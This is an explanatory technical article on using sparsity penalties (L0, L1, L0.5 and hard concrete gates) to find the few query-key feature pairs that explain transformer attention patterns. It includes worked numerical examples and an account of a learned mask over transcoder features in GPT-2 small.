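# Sparsity penalties for finding the query-key pairs that matter in attention

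## What are query-key pairs, and why look for a small set of them?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads move information from one token's position to another. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it. These weights, called the attention pattern, determine where the head copies information from.

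Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks through their internal computations, can easily read an attention pattern off a model, but explaining the pattern is harder. The pattern comes from two kinds of vectors, a query from the attending token and a key from each token it may attend to. One approach is to split both into simpler parts, called features, and search for the few pairs of a query feature and a key feature that account for the pattern. Sparsity penalties, which increase the training loss for each part in use, are one way to find these pairs.

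### From the residual stream to an attention pattern

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a description of attention heads that much later work follows. Each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and to which every layer adds its output. Write $x_t$ for this vector at the attending position and $x_s$ for the same vector at a position it may attend to. A head multiplies them by two learned matrices and, in many models, adds a learned constant vector, or bias:

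$$q_t = W_Q x_t + b_Q, \qquad k_s = W_K x_s + b_K$$

The query $q_t$ and the key $k_s$ are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Their dot product, divided by the square root of their length $d$, is the attention score:

$$e_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores for one attending token into weights that are positive and sum to one:

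$$A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(e_{ts})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(e_{tr})}$$

The sum runs over the attending token and everything before it, because a language model of this kind has no access to later text.

Elhage and colleagues separate the part of a head that computes the scores, the QK circuit, from the part that determines what the head copies once the attention weights are fixed, the OV (output-value) circuit. They justify this with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and runs it again with those patterns fixed. In the attention-only models they studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so one can study what heads copy without asking why they attend where they do. Query-key pairs concern the question of why heads attend where they do.

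Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. Much of the later algebra depends on this property. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states it as a theorem and concludes that attention depends only on the differences between scores. Differences among low scores, however, have little effect. If the highest score is 10, a key that scores −2 receives a weight of roughly 0.000006, and lowering its score by another 3 has no visible effect on the pattern.

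### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector are poor units of explanation because the coordinate axes have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way also leaves their dot products unchanged. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to find more useful directions, called features, each active on only some inputs.

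The most common network for this purpose is the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. As *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the dictionary has many more features than the vector has dimensions, so a small subset of them can reconstruct any given input.

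A transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it reads one activation and predicts a different one. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders to imitate a transformer's MLP sublayers, which process each position separately. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the network scales by that activation and adds to the output. One feature in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, responded most to word endings such as "owsky" and "chenko", which suggests that it picks out Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison on another model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The sample was small, and the researchers did the rating themselves. The comparison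 also covered only MLP sublayers, so it supports the general method more than its use on attention.

A transcoder for attention predicts the queries or the keys from the residual stream. A researcher can also train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and multiply each decoder direction by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Either way, each query and key becomes a weighted sum of a few feature vectors, plus a bias and some reconstruction error.

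### Token links and feature pairs

"Query-key pair" can refer to two things. One is a token link, which is a connection between two positions in one head on one text, such as token 12 attending to token 5. Each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token, so a text of 1,000 tokens allows 500,500 links in each head. Some methods try to keep the number of these links small. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) penalises their expected number.

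A feature pair consists of one query feature and one key feature whose joint presence changes a head's attention score. The same pair can help produce thousands of token links in different documents, and a single link usually rests on several pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt mentions an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Query-side features for "Mary" interacted with key-side features for "the token after Mary", and query-side features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with their key-side counterparts. Combining query features from one of these groups with key features from the other contributed little. The number of feature pairs is therefore different from the number of tokens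 a head attends to, and neither can be inferred from the other.

### Multiplying out the score

Write the query as a bias plus a sum of feature vectors $u_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the key as a bias plus a sum of feature vectors $v_j$ with activations $c_j$:

$$q = \beta_Q + \sum_i a_i u_i, \qquad k = \beta_K + \sum_j c_j v_j$$

The biases $\beta_Q$ and $\beta_K$ collect every constant contribution, from the head and from the dictionary alike. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives four groups of terms:

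$$e = \sum_{i,j} a_i c_j M_{ij} \;+\; \sum_i a_i \frac{u_i \cdot \beta_K}{\sqrt{d}} \;+\; \sum_j c_j \frac{\beta_Q \cdot v_j}{\sqrt{d}} \;+\; \frac{\beta_Q \cdot \beta_K}{\sqrt{d}}$$

with $M_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \sqrt{d}$. The table $M$ is the feature map. Each entry gives the score that a feature pair contributes in one head when both features have an activation of one. The entries depend on the weights alone, while the activations depend on the text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, derive the same expansion for sparse autoencoder features on the residual stream. They leave out the reconstruction error, whereas Kamath and colleagues keep it as a further component on each side, which adds terms in which the error on one side meets the features, bias or error on the other.

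Two of the four groups don't affect the attention pattern. For a given attending token, the query is the same for every key, so the second group (query features with the key bias) and the fourth each add a constant to every score in the row, which the softmax cancels. The third group (the query bias with key features) does affect the pattern, because different tokens have different key features active.

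Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved the corresponding result for a head's own biases and checked it numerically. They took versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and replaced all the key biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. Accuracy on a sentiment classification task stayed at 0.9644, but fell to 0.7007 when they did the same to the query biases. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch without key biases and got a test loss of 2.9250, compared with 2.9251 with them.

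The surviving bias term makes a head attend more to certain keys, whatever the query features are. In the Aunt Mary Sue example, Kamath and colleagues found that the query-side bias interacted with name-related key features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names in general. A list of feature pairs therefore cannot fully explain an attention pattern, because some of the attention a token receives depends on a key feature that is not paired with any query feature.

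The cancellation requires the key bias to contribute equally at every position. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, break that condition. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the interaction between a query feature and the key bias changes with the distance between the two tokens and no longer cancels. The entries of the feature map also depend on distance. GPT-2 does not use rotary embeddings, but the Pythia models, another family common in this research, do (*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, 2026).

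Most transformers also normalise the residual stream before a head reads it, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. That size depends on all the active features together, so applying the expansion to residual stream features one at a time is an approximation. Liu and Deng compared scores with and without per-feature normalisation in 128 heads of Google's Gemma-2-9B and found that features kept nearly the same ranking, with average rank correlations between about 0.88 and 0.99. This comparison does not measure the error relative to the model's own normalisation, which applies to the full vector. A transcoder that takes the normalised stream as input and predicts queries and keys directly avoids the problem.

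### A worked example with two keys

An example head has two query features and two key features, with the biases left out. The attending token has query activations (2, 1). Key A has activations (1, 0) and key B has (0, 2). The feature map is [[1.5, 0.1], [0.2, 0.3]], with a row for each query feature and a column for each key feature.

Key A has only its first feature active, so its score is 2 × 1 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 3.2. Key B has only its second feature active, so its score is 2 × 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.0. The softmax of 3.2 and 1.0 is about 0.90 and 0.10. A larger entry doesn't always add more to a score, because the activations differ. Here the 0.1 entry adds 0.4, while the 0.2 entry adds 0.2.

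Now set every entry except 1.5 to zero. The scores become 3.0 and 0, and the pattern becomes about 0.95 and 0.05. To express how far this is from the original, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true pattern $P$ and a reconstructed pattern $R$ over the same keys, it is

$$D(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_s P_s \ln\frac{P_s}{R_s}$$

The measure is zero when the patterns agree exactly and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Each key's log ratio is weighted by its true attention, so an error on a key that receives almost no attention has little effect on the total unless the reconstruction gives that key substantial weight. The order of the two patterns matters. Here the terms are about −0.051 for key A and 0.074 for key B, which sum to about 0.023 nats.

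| Entries kept | Score of A | Score of B | Pattern (A, B) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.5 only | 3.0 | 0 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.92, 0.08 | 0.002 |
| All except 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.77 |

Keeping one of the four entries recovers most of the pattern but halves the weight on key B. Adding a second entry cuts the divergence by more than a factor of ten. The two entries still missing would add 0.2 to A's score and 0.4 to B's, but only the 0.2 difference between them affects the pattern. Whether one pair is enough or two are needed depends on how much error is acceptable, so a count of retained pairs means little without the corresponding error.

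The bias terms have the effects the algebra predicts. If the key bias interacts with the first query feature and contributes 0.7 per unit of activation, both scores rise by 1.4, to 4.6 and 2.4, and the pattern remains 0.90 and 0.10. If the query bias instead contributes 0.5 per unit of the second key feature, only key B's score changes, because only key B has that feature. Its score rises from 1.0 to 2.0, and the pattern shifts to about 0.77 and 0.23.

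### Why a short list

An attention pattern shows where a head attends but not why. Researchers have argued for years over how much such patterns explain, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to the wave of attention visualisations that followed the first transformers. The attention score between two tokens is hardly more informative. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score is a dot product, a single number that hides how the tokens interact.

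Kamath and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their earlier work, which traced how one feature influenced another while holding attention patterns fixed. When a text about an Aunt Sally breaks off at a later "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". The earlier method showed that information moved from the first "Sally" to the end of the text, but not why the heads attended to that token rather than another. Feature pairs suggested that the relevant heads did so because they combined a match on names in general with a match on names of aunts and uncles.

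The full expansion contains the reason for a score, but it has too many terms for anyone to read. With 20 features active on each side, a single score has 400 pair terms. The map of all possible feature pairs is far larger. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses two dictionaries of 2,400 features each, so its learned mask starts with about 69 million entries for one layer of GPT-2 small. Few of those entries are exactly zero, because queries and keys have so few dimensions. Two random directions in a 64-dimensional space typically have a cosine of around 0.125, positive or negative, so even unrelated features contribute something to the score. Elhage and colleagues had the same problem with tables of whole tokens, where a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives 2.5 billion entries per matrix. They compared their understanding of such a model to knowing what it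 means to query a large database, where the procedure is clear but there is too much content to hold in one's head.

A much shorter list might be enough, because many of the small entries may be interference between unrelated features, and because the softmax discards any change that raises all scores equally or only rearranges the low ones. But small entries can add up. In the two-key example, three minor entries doubled the weight on key B, and a real score may contain hundreds.

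## How does a sparsity penalty choose what to keep?

Because small entries of the feature map can add up, deleting every entry below some size is a crude way to shorten the list. An alternative is to train a mask, which holds one multiplier for each entry. A multiplier of one leaves a feature pair as it was, and a multiplier of zero removes it. Training looks for the multipliers $m$ that minimise a sum of two terms:

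$$\text{error}(m) + \lambda\,\Omega(m)$$

The error measures how far the reconstructed attention pattern is from the true one. The penalty $\Omega$ grows with the number or size of the multipliers in use, and the strength $\lambda$ sets how much the error can rise in exchange for a smaller penalty. Which multipliers stay in use depends as much on the shape of $\Omega$ as on $\lambda$.

### The count and its substitutes

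The penalty that matches the goal is L0, the number of nonzero entries:

$$\|m\|_0 = \sum_i \mathbb{1}[m_i \neq 0]$$

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, give two reasons why training can't minimise this count directly. First, neural networks learn by gradient descent, which moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Changing an entry from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves the count the same, so L0 has a slope of zero except where an entry is exactly zero and the count jumps. The slope therefore gives gradient descent no direction for reducing the count. Second, trying every combination is infeasible because $n$ entries have $2^n$ on-off settings. For the 69 million entries of the GPT-2 small mask, that number has more than 20 million digits.

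Researchers therefore train with penalties that do have a slope. L1 adds up absolute values, and L0.5 adds up their square roots:

$$\|m\|_1 = \sum_i |m_i|, \qquad \|m\|_{0.5}^{0.5} = \sum_i \sqrt{|m_i|}$$

As the exponent falls from 1 towards 0, the penalty gets closer to a count of the nonzero values, called L0. Some methods lower the exponent gradually during training. Even when researchers train with a different penalty, they often measure the result with L0. For example, in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trained with L1 and evaluated with L0.

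### One entry at a time

The differences are easiest to see with a single entry. Let $a$ be the positive value that would fit best without a penalty (it is unrelated to the activations $a_i$), and minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m-a)^2 + 0.5\,\Omega(m)$$

With L0, the total of error and penalty is always lowest at either $m = a$ or $m = 0$. Setting $m = a$ leaves only the penalty of 0.5, while setting $m = 0$ leaves only the error of $a^2/2$. L0 therefore keeps the entry, with its value unchanged, when $a$ exceeds 1.

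With L1, the slope for positive $m$ is $m - a + 0.5$, which is zero at $m = a - 0.5$. The penalty reduces every $a$ above 0.5 by 0.5 and sets every smaller $a$ to zero.

With L0.5, the slope is zero where $m + 0.25/\sqrt{m} = a$. This equation can have a solution that still costs more than $m = 0$, so one has to compare the two costs. Zero wins until $a$ reaches about 0.945, and at that point the best $m$ jumps to about 0.63. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *L1/2 Regularization*, set out the thresholds for all three penalties side by side. For an error of $\frac{1}{2}(m-a)^2$ and a general strength $\lambda$, they become:

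| Penalty | Keeps entries above | Smallest value kept | Result for $a = 0.8$ | Result for $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ (here 1) | $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ (here 1) | 0 | 2 |
| L1 | $\lambda$ (here 0.5) | just above 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| L0.5 | $\frac{3}{2}\lambda^{2/3}$ (here 0.945) | $\lambda^{2/3}$ (here 0.63) | 0 | 1.81 |

Above its threshold, L0.5 has an exact solution, the half-thresholding formula:

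$$m = \frac{2a}{3}\left(1 + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{3} - \frac{2}{3}\arccos\left(\frac{\lambda}{4}\left(\frac{a}{3}\right)^{-3/2}\right)\right)\right)$$

All three thresholds rise with $\lambda$, so the experimenter partly chooses how many entries survive. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained L1 autoencoders on a toy model that packs 32 known features into 8 dimensions. Raising the penalty strength from 0.003 to 0.1 cut the average number of active features from 14.7 to 4.4, while the reconstruction error rose more than fourfold. Training can also adjust the strength to hold the error at a chosen level, instead of the experimenter fixing it by hand.

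### Shrinkage

L1 reduces every entry it keeps by the same amount, however large the entry is. Researchers call this bias shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate it with a single feature whose true activation is 1 and whose trained activation is 1/2, which is the one-entry problem above with $a = 1$. L0.5 also shrinks the entries it keeps, but it shrinks large ones less. An entry of 2 loses about 0.19, and an entry of 10 loses about 0.08.

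Shrinking the values in a mask would flatten the attention pattern, because the softmax depends on differences between scores. In the earlier two-key example, multiplying every entry of the feature map by 0.75 would reduce the score difference from 2.2 to 1.65 and change the weights from 0.90 and 0.10 to about 0.84 and 0.16. The error term limits this shrinkage during training but doesn't eliminate it.

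Shrinkage can be large in sparse autoencoders. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) reports that, in five of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model, vectors reconstructed by L1 autoencoders had on average only 84 to 89 per cent of their original length. One remedy is to use the penalty only to select features, and then to refit their sizes without it. Retraining the decoder and a scaling factor, with the encoder fixed, lowered the squared error by about 9 per cent and undid about 24 per cent of the damage to the model's predictions. In Bal's toy model, a similar refit raised activations by 22.5 per cent and closed 91.2 per cent of the reconstruction gap. Shrinkage thus explained most of the gap in the toy model, but in Pythia-70m most of the error remained after the refit.

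Refitting feature sizes may not be enough, because the penalty can also lead a dictionary to learn worse directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead trained an encoder with two parts. One part selects which features are on, the other estimates how active they are, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. In typical settings, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, this method needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

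Unlike L0, the L1 and L0.5 penalties can also be lowered by rescaling alone. An autoencoder can halve its activations and double its decoder vectors, which lowers the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every decoder vector. A mask has the same problem if the feature map can change while the mask trains, because larger map entries can offset smaller multipliers and keep the scores the same.

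### Local minima

L1 is convex, so when the error is also convex, as in the one-entry problem, any point where gradient descent settles has the lowest possible loss. L0.5 is not convex, and its slope grows without bound as $m$ approaches zero. Zero is therefore always a local minimum, where any small step raises the loss, even when a solution further away is much better.

When $a = 2$, as before, the best solution is 1.81, with a total loss of about 0.69, compared with 2 at zero. But an entry that starts below about 0.016 still shrinks to zero and stays there. If early training happens to push a useful feature pair close to zero, the penalty makes it hard for the pair to recover.

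The opposite mistake happens at $a = 0.8$. Zero gives the lowest total loss, 0.32, but there is a second local minimum near 0.41 with a loss of about 0.40. An entry that starts at 1 stops at this second minimum. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* starts its mask with every multiplier at one. By this reasoning, such a mask could keep some borderline pairs even though removing them would lower the total loss.

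With many entries, it is usually impractical to check for a better solution elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues prove that an algorithm built on the half-thresholding formula converges to a local minimum under certain conditions, including a small enough $\lambda$. Their proof covers linear problems with a squared error, so it does not apply to a mask trained through a softmax, which has a different error term.

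### Random gates

Louizos and colleagues keep the count and make it trainable by adding randomness. They write each entry as a value $\theta_i$ times a gate $z_i$, which is 1 with a learned probability $\pi_i$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of open gates is the sum of these probabilities, so training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{error}(\theta \odot z)\big] + \lambda \sum_i \pi_i$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Unlike the count, the sum of probabilities changes smoothly.

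In the one-entry problem, the best value for an open gate is $\theta = a$, so there is no shrinkage. With this value, the expected penalized loss is $(1-\pi)\,a^2/2 + 0.5\,\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the gate is open. Its slope with respect to $\pi$ is $0.5 - a^2/2$. For $a = 2$ the slope is −1.5, so training raises $\pi$ to 1. For $a = 0.8$ the slope is +0.18, so $\pi$ falls to 0. The slope changes sign at $a = 1$, which is the same threshold as with L0.

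With many gates, computing the expected error exactly would mean averaging over all $2^n$ settings, so training has to draw random samples. A sampled gate is either 0 or 1, and nudging its probability usually leaves the sample unchanged, which brings back the missing gradient. Louizos and colleagues solve this with a relaxation, a continuous gate that behaves almost like an on-off switch. They call its distribution the hard concrete:

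$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \ln\alpha}{\tau}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s}))$$

First, $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function turns it, together with the learned parameter $\ln\alpha$, into a number $s$ between 0 and 1, and a low temperature $\tau$ pushes $s$ towards the two ends. The next step stretches the range to run from $\gamma$, slightly below 0, to $\zeta$, slightly above 1. The last step clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1, so that the gate can be exactly closed or exactly open. Since the randomness comes only from $u$, the gate has a gradient with respect to $\ln\alpha$ whenever it lands between the two ends. The penalty is the total probability that gates are not closed:

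$$\lambda \sum_i \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\ln\alpha_i - \tau \ln\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

Louizos and colleagues used $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\tau = 2/3$. With these settings, a gate with $\ln\alpha = 0$ is closed in about 17 per cent of samples, fully open in another 17 per cent and somewhere in between in the rest. After training, they drop the randomness and set each gate to

$$\hat{z} = \min\big(1, \max(0, \text{sigmoid}(\ln\alpha)(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

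This closes every gate whose $\ln\alpha$ is below about −2.4. A gate at that boundary was at least partly open in about 31 per cent of training samples, so the expected number of open gates during training can differ from the number that remain open at the end.

The strength of the penalty also affects what is kept. Louizos and colleagues gave each input and hidden unit in a small classifier of handwritten digits its own gate. Using the same strength for all layers kept 219 of 784 input units, 214 of 300 units in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second, with a test error of 1.4 per cent. Using a separate strength for each layer kept 266, 88 and 33 units, with an error of 1.8 per cent.

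### Penalising activations or penalising a mask

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* uses an L0.5 penalty twice, for different purposes. While the two transcoders train, the penalty applies to feature activations:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{a_i} + \sum_j \sqrt{c_j}$$

It limits how many query and key features fire on a token. In the second stage the penalty applies to the mask, which has an entry for each head $h$, query feature $i$ and key feature $j$:

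$$\sum_{h,i,j} \sqrt{|m_{hij}|}$$

A sparsity penalty on the mask limits how many feature pairs may interact at all. The mask stays the same for every text, while the activations change from token to token.

Neither penalty can replace the other. Cutting the active features from 20 to 10 on both the query and key sides reduces the pair terms in a score from 400 to 100. But different features fire on other tokens, so almost any pair might still contribute somewhere in a large text corpus. A mask can remove most of those pairs while all 20 features on each side still fire.

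The two penalties also treat rare events differently. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens. An activation penalty applies only on those tokens, and so does the error from getting the activation wrong. Both terms are proportional to $p$, which cancels, so a rare feature should shrink as much as a common one. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this result for a single feature. But it also finds that frequency mattered in Pythia-70m, where features with frequent but weak activations shrank most, so the single-feature calculation evidently omits something that affects shrinkage.

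With a mask, frequency matters even in the simplest case. Suppose a feature pair adds $g$ to the score whenever it occurs, which happens for a fraction $p$ of token pairs. The average squared error in the score plus the penalty on its multiplier is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,g^2(m-1)^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(m)$$

Dividing by $pg^2$ gives the one-entry problem with $a = 1$ and a strength of $\lambda/(pg^2)$. A pair that adds 4 to the score in 1 per cent of cases has $pg^2 = 0.16$, while a pair that adds 0.6 in half of all cases has 0.18. A strengthening penalty therefore removes the rare pair first, although that pair may determine where the head attends whenever it occurs. Training masks on the KL divergence between attention patterns changes the error term, but the error is still averaged over text, so rare pairs are at the same disadvantage.

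### Why a mask needs a cut-off

Counting active features is simple when a function such as ReLU sets inactive ones exactly to zero, but mask entries are ordinary trained numbers, and gradient descent rarely makes them exactly zero even when zero is optimal. With an L1 strength of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, an entry that should be zero can alternate between about 0.002 and −0.003 indefinitely. L0.5 can overshoot much further because its slope is so steep near zero. At $m = 0.0001$, with the same strength and step size, the slope is 25, and a single step moves the entry to about −0.25. Adding a small constant under the square root makes the steps smaller but doesn't make them end at exactly zero.

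Some methods produce exact zeros by design. Hard concrete gates clip small values to zero, and the algorithm whose convergence Zeng and colleagues studied applies the half-thresholding formula at every step. A mask trained by plain gradient descent instead needs a cut-off size below which an entry counts as removed.

How much the cut-off affects the count depends on the penalty. L1 can leave useful entries at any size above zero, so they may be hard to distinguish from small values left over from training. L0.5 tends to leave a gap between the entries near zero and the ones it keeps. In the one-entry problem, no nonzero minimum lies below a third of the target $a$, so a multiplier with a target of 1 should settle either near zero or above about 0.33. Interactions between pairs can shift those targets and blur the gap, so it is worth checking whether the count changes when the cut-off moves.

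The reconstruction error should be computed with the mask after the cut, because the small terms the cut removes can add up. If 400 of these terms each add 0.003 to a score, removing them lowers the score by 1.2, which is enough to change an attention pattern noticeably.

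## How were the important feature pairs in GPT-2 found with a learned mask?

Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask of this kind on GPT-2 small in 2024 and described it in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, an informal post from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program. Their work appears to be the first attempt to put a sparsity penalty on feature pairs. A year later, Kamath and colleagues expanded attention scores in the same way and wrote that earlier studies had explored the strategy in less depth.

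First, two transcoders learn query features and key features that reproduce the attention pattern. Then a mask is trained to identify which pairs of those features are needed to reproduce it.

### Two problems with ordinary dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder normally learns to rebuild one activation vector at a time. Wynroe and Sharkey argue that this approach causes two problems with queries and keys.

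The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query when the key is fixed and linear in the key when the query is fixed. A query feature's effect on the attention pattern therefore depends on which key features are present. Separate dictionaries for queries and keys would list the features of each without showing which key features matter to which query features.

The other problem is that much of the variation in queries and keys has no effect on attention. The residual stream also carries information meant for later layers, and this information changes the queries and keys unless every head's matrices map it to zero. A dictionary that minimises squared error has to reproduce all of this variation. Suppose a reconstructed query is wrong by a vector $\delta$. The score for the key at position $s$ then changes by $\delta \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}$. If that change is the same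 for every key, the softmax cancels it. If it affects only keys with very low scores, the attention pattern barely changes. The squared error is $\|\delta\|^2$ either way, so the dictionary uses capacity on differences that have little or no effect on the attention pattern.

### Training transcoders on the attention pattern

Wynroe and Sharkey addressed the second problem by scoring the dictionaries on the attention pattern itself. Both transcoders read the normalised residual stream at the start of a layer. One predicts the queries for all the layer's heads, and the other predicts the keys. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, with 64 numbers in each query or key, so each transcoder outputs 768 numbers. Every feature's decoder vector has a separate piece for each head, so a query feature can matter a lot in one head and very little in another.

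Write $A(q, k)$ for the pattern that a set of queries and keys produces, $P = A(q,k)$ for the model's true pattern, and $\hat{q}$ and $\hat{k}$ for the transcoders' reconstructions. Leaving out the weights on the individual KL terms, and putting the true pattern first as before, the training loss is

$$D\big(P \,\|\, A(\hat{q},\hat{k})\big) + D\big(P \,\|\, A(q,\hat{k})\big) + D\big(P \,\|\, A(\hat{q},k)\big) + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \sqrt{a_i} + \sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\Big)$$

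The first term compares the true pattern with one built entirely from reconstructions. The second and third terms each use a reconstruction on one side and the model's own vectors on the other. The last term is the L0.5 penalty on feature activations.

The two mixed terms keep the transcoders from learning queries and keys that match each other but not the model. Rotating all queries and keys together leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect the first term. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (2, 0) have a dot product of 2. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (0, 2), whose dot product is also 2. But the turned query and the original key have a dot product of 0, so a mixed term would change. Wynroe and Sharkey also added these terms to make early training more stable. When a commenter asked how much the terms mattered, the two replied that runs without them still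 converged, but took longer and reconstructed slightly worse. They had no like-for-like comparison and thought that better tuning might make the terms unnecessary.

Wynroe and Sharkey told the same commenter that they had briefly tried training dictionaries for ordinary reconstruction early in the project. Those dictionaries, trained on squared error, needed around 16,000 features to reproduce attention patterns about as well as the pattern-trained transcoders did with 2,400 per side. They took this as further evidence that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention, but cautioned that they had spent little time on the dictionaries and probably hadn't trained them well, which may explain part of the gap.

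*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, an account of a two-week sprint in the same program, reports similar difficulties with ordinary autoencoders trained on the queries and keys of single heads. One was L5H1 in GPT-2 small (layer 5, head 1, counting both from zero), an induction head, which attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The query dictionary averaged 91 active features and had a recovered loss of 97.6 per cent, a measure of how much of the model's performance survives when reconstructions replace the originals. Yet on a test sentence the reconstructed head gave the correct token only 0.13 of its attention, against 0.63 in the original model. This is one prompt and one head, but it shows that recovered loss can be high even when the attention pattern is poorly reconstructed. For another head, L4H11, it was hard to reduce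 the number of active features without losing most of the recovered loss, and the write-up suggests training on the attention pattern as a possible remedy.

### Why the largest entries are not enough

With the transcoders trained, Wynroe and Sharkey multiplied out their decoder vectors to get the feature map. For head $h$, query feature $i$ and key feature $j$, the entry is

$$M_{hij} = \frac{u_i^{(h)} \cdot v_j^{(h)}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

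where $u_i^{(h)}$ and $v_j^{(h)}$ are the pieces of the two decoder vectors that belong to that head. Two dictionaries of 2,400 features and 12 heads give 2,400 × 2,400 × 12, or about 69 million entries. (The post writes the last factor as the head dimension, but that is 64 and would give about 369 million.)

The simplest next step would be to sort the entries by size and keep the largest. Wynroe and Sharkey give two objections.

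The entries don't include how active the features usually are. The feature map assumes activations of one, but typical activations may be far higher or lower. For example, an entry of 0.5 adds 12 to the score if its features typically reach activations of 6 and 4. An entry of 3 would rank far higher in the sorted list, but it adds only 0.6 if its features typically reach 0.5 and 0.4.

They also don't show whether the two features ever occur together. A query feature for Python code and a key feature for cooking instructions might have a large entry but almost never appear in the same document. Order matters too, because a key feature that fires only at the end of documents can't affect queries from the beginning. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that the model may learn to place such queries and keys close together. This would save space without causing interference, but it would produce large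 entries that don't affect attention.

### Training the mask

The mask $m$ has one multiplier for every entry of the feature map, and all of them start at one. The reconstructed score no longer comes from a reconstructed query and key. Apart from a bias term discussed below, it is the sum

$$\hat{e}^{\,h}_{ts} = \sum_{i,j} a_i(t)\, m_{hij} M_{hij}\, c_j(s)$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the activation of query feature $i$ at the attending token and $c_j(s)$ is that of key feature $j$ at the other token. Wynroe and Sharkey trained the mask to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting pattern and the true one, plus an L0.5 penalty on the multipliers. They describe training only a mask in this step, which suggests that the transcoders stayed fixed. If so, the feature map couldn't grow to offset shrinking multipliers.

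The slope of the KL term shows how training on real text deals with both objections. With the true pattern $P$ first and the reconstructed pattern $R$ second, the slope for one multiplier, summed over a text, is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial m_{hij}} = M_{hij} \sum_t \sum_{s \le t} \big(R^h_{ts} - P^h_{ts}\big)\, a_i(t)\, c_j(s)$$

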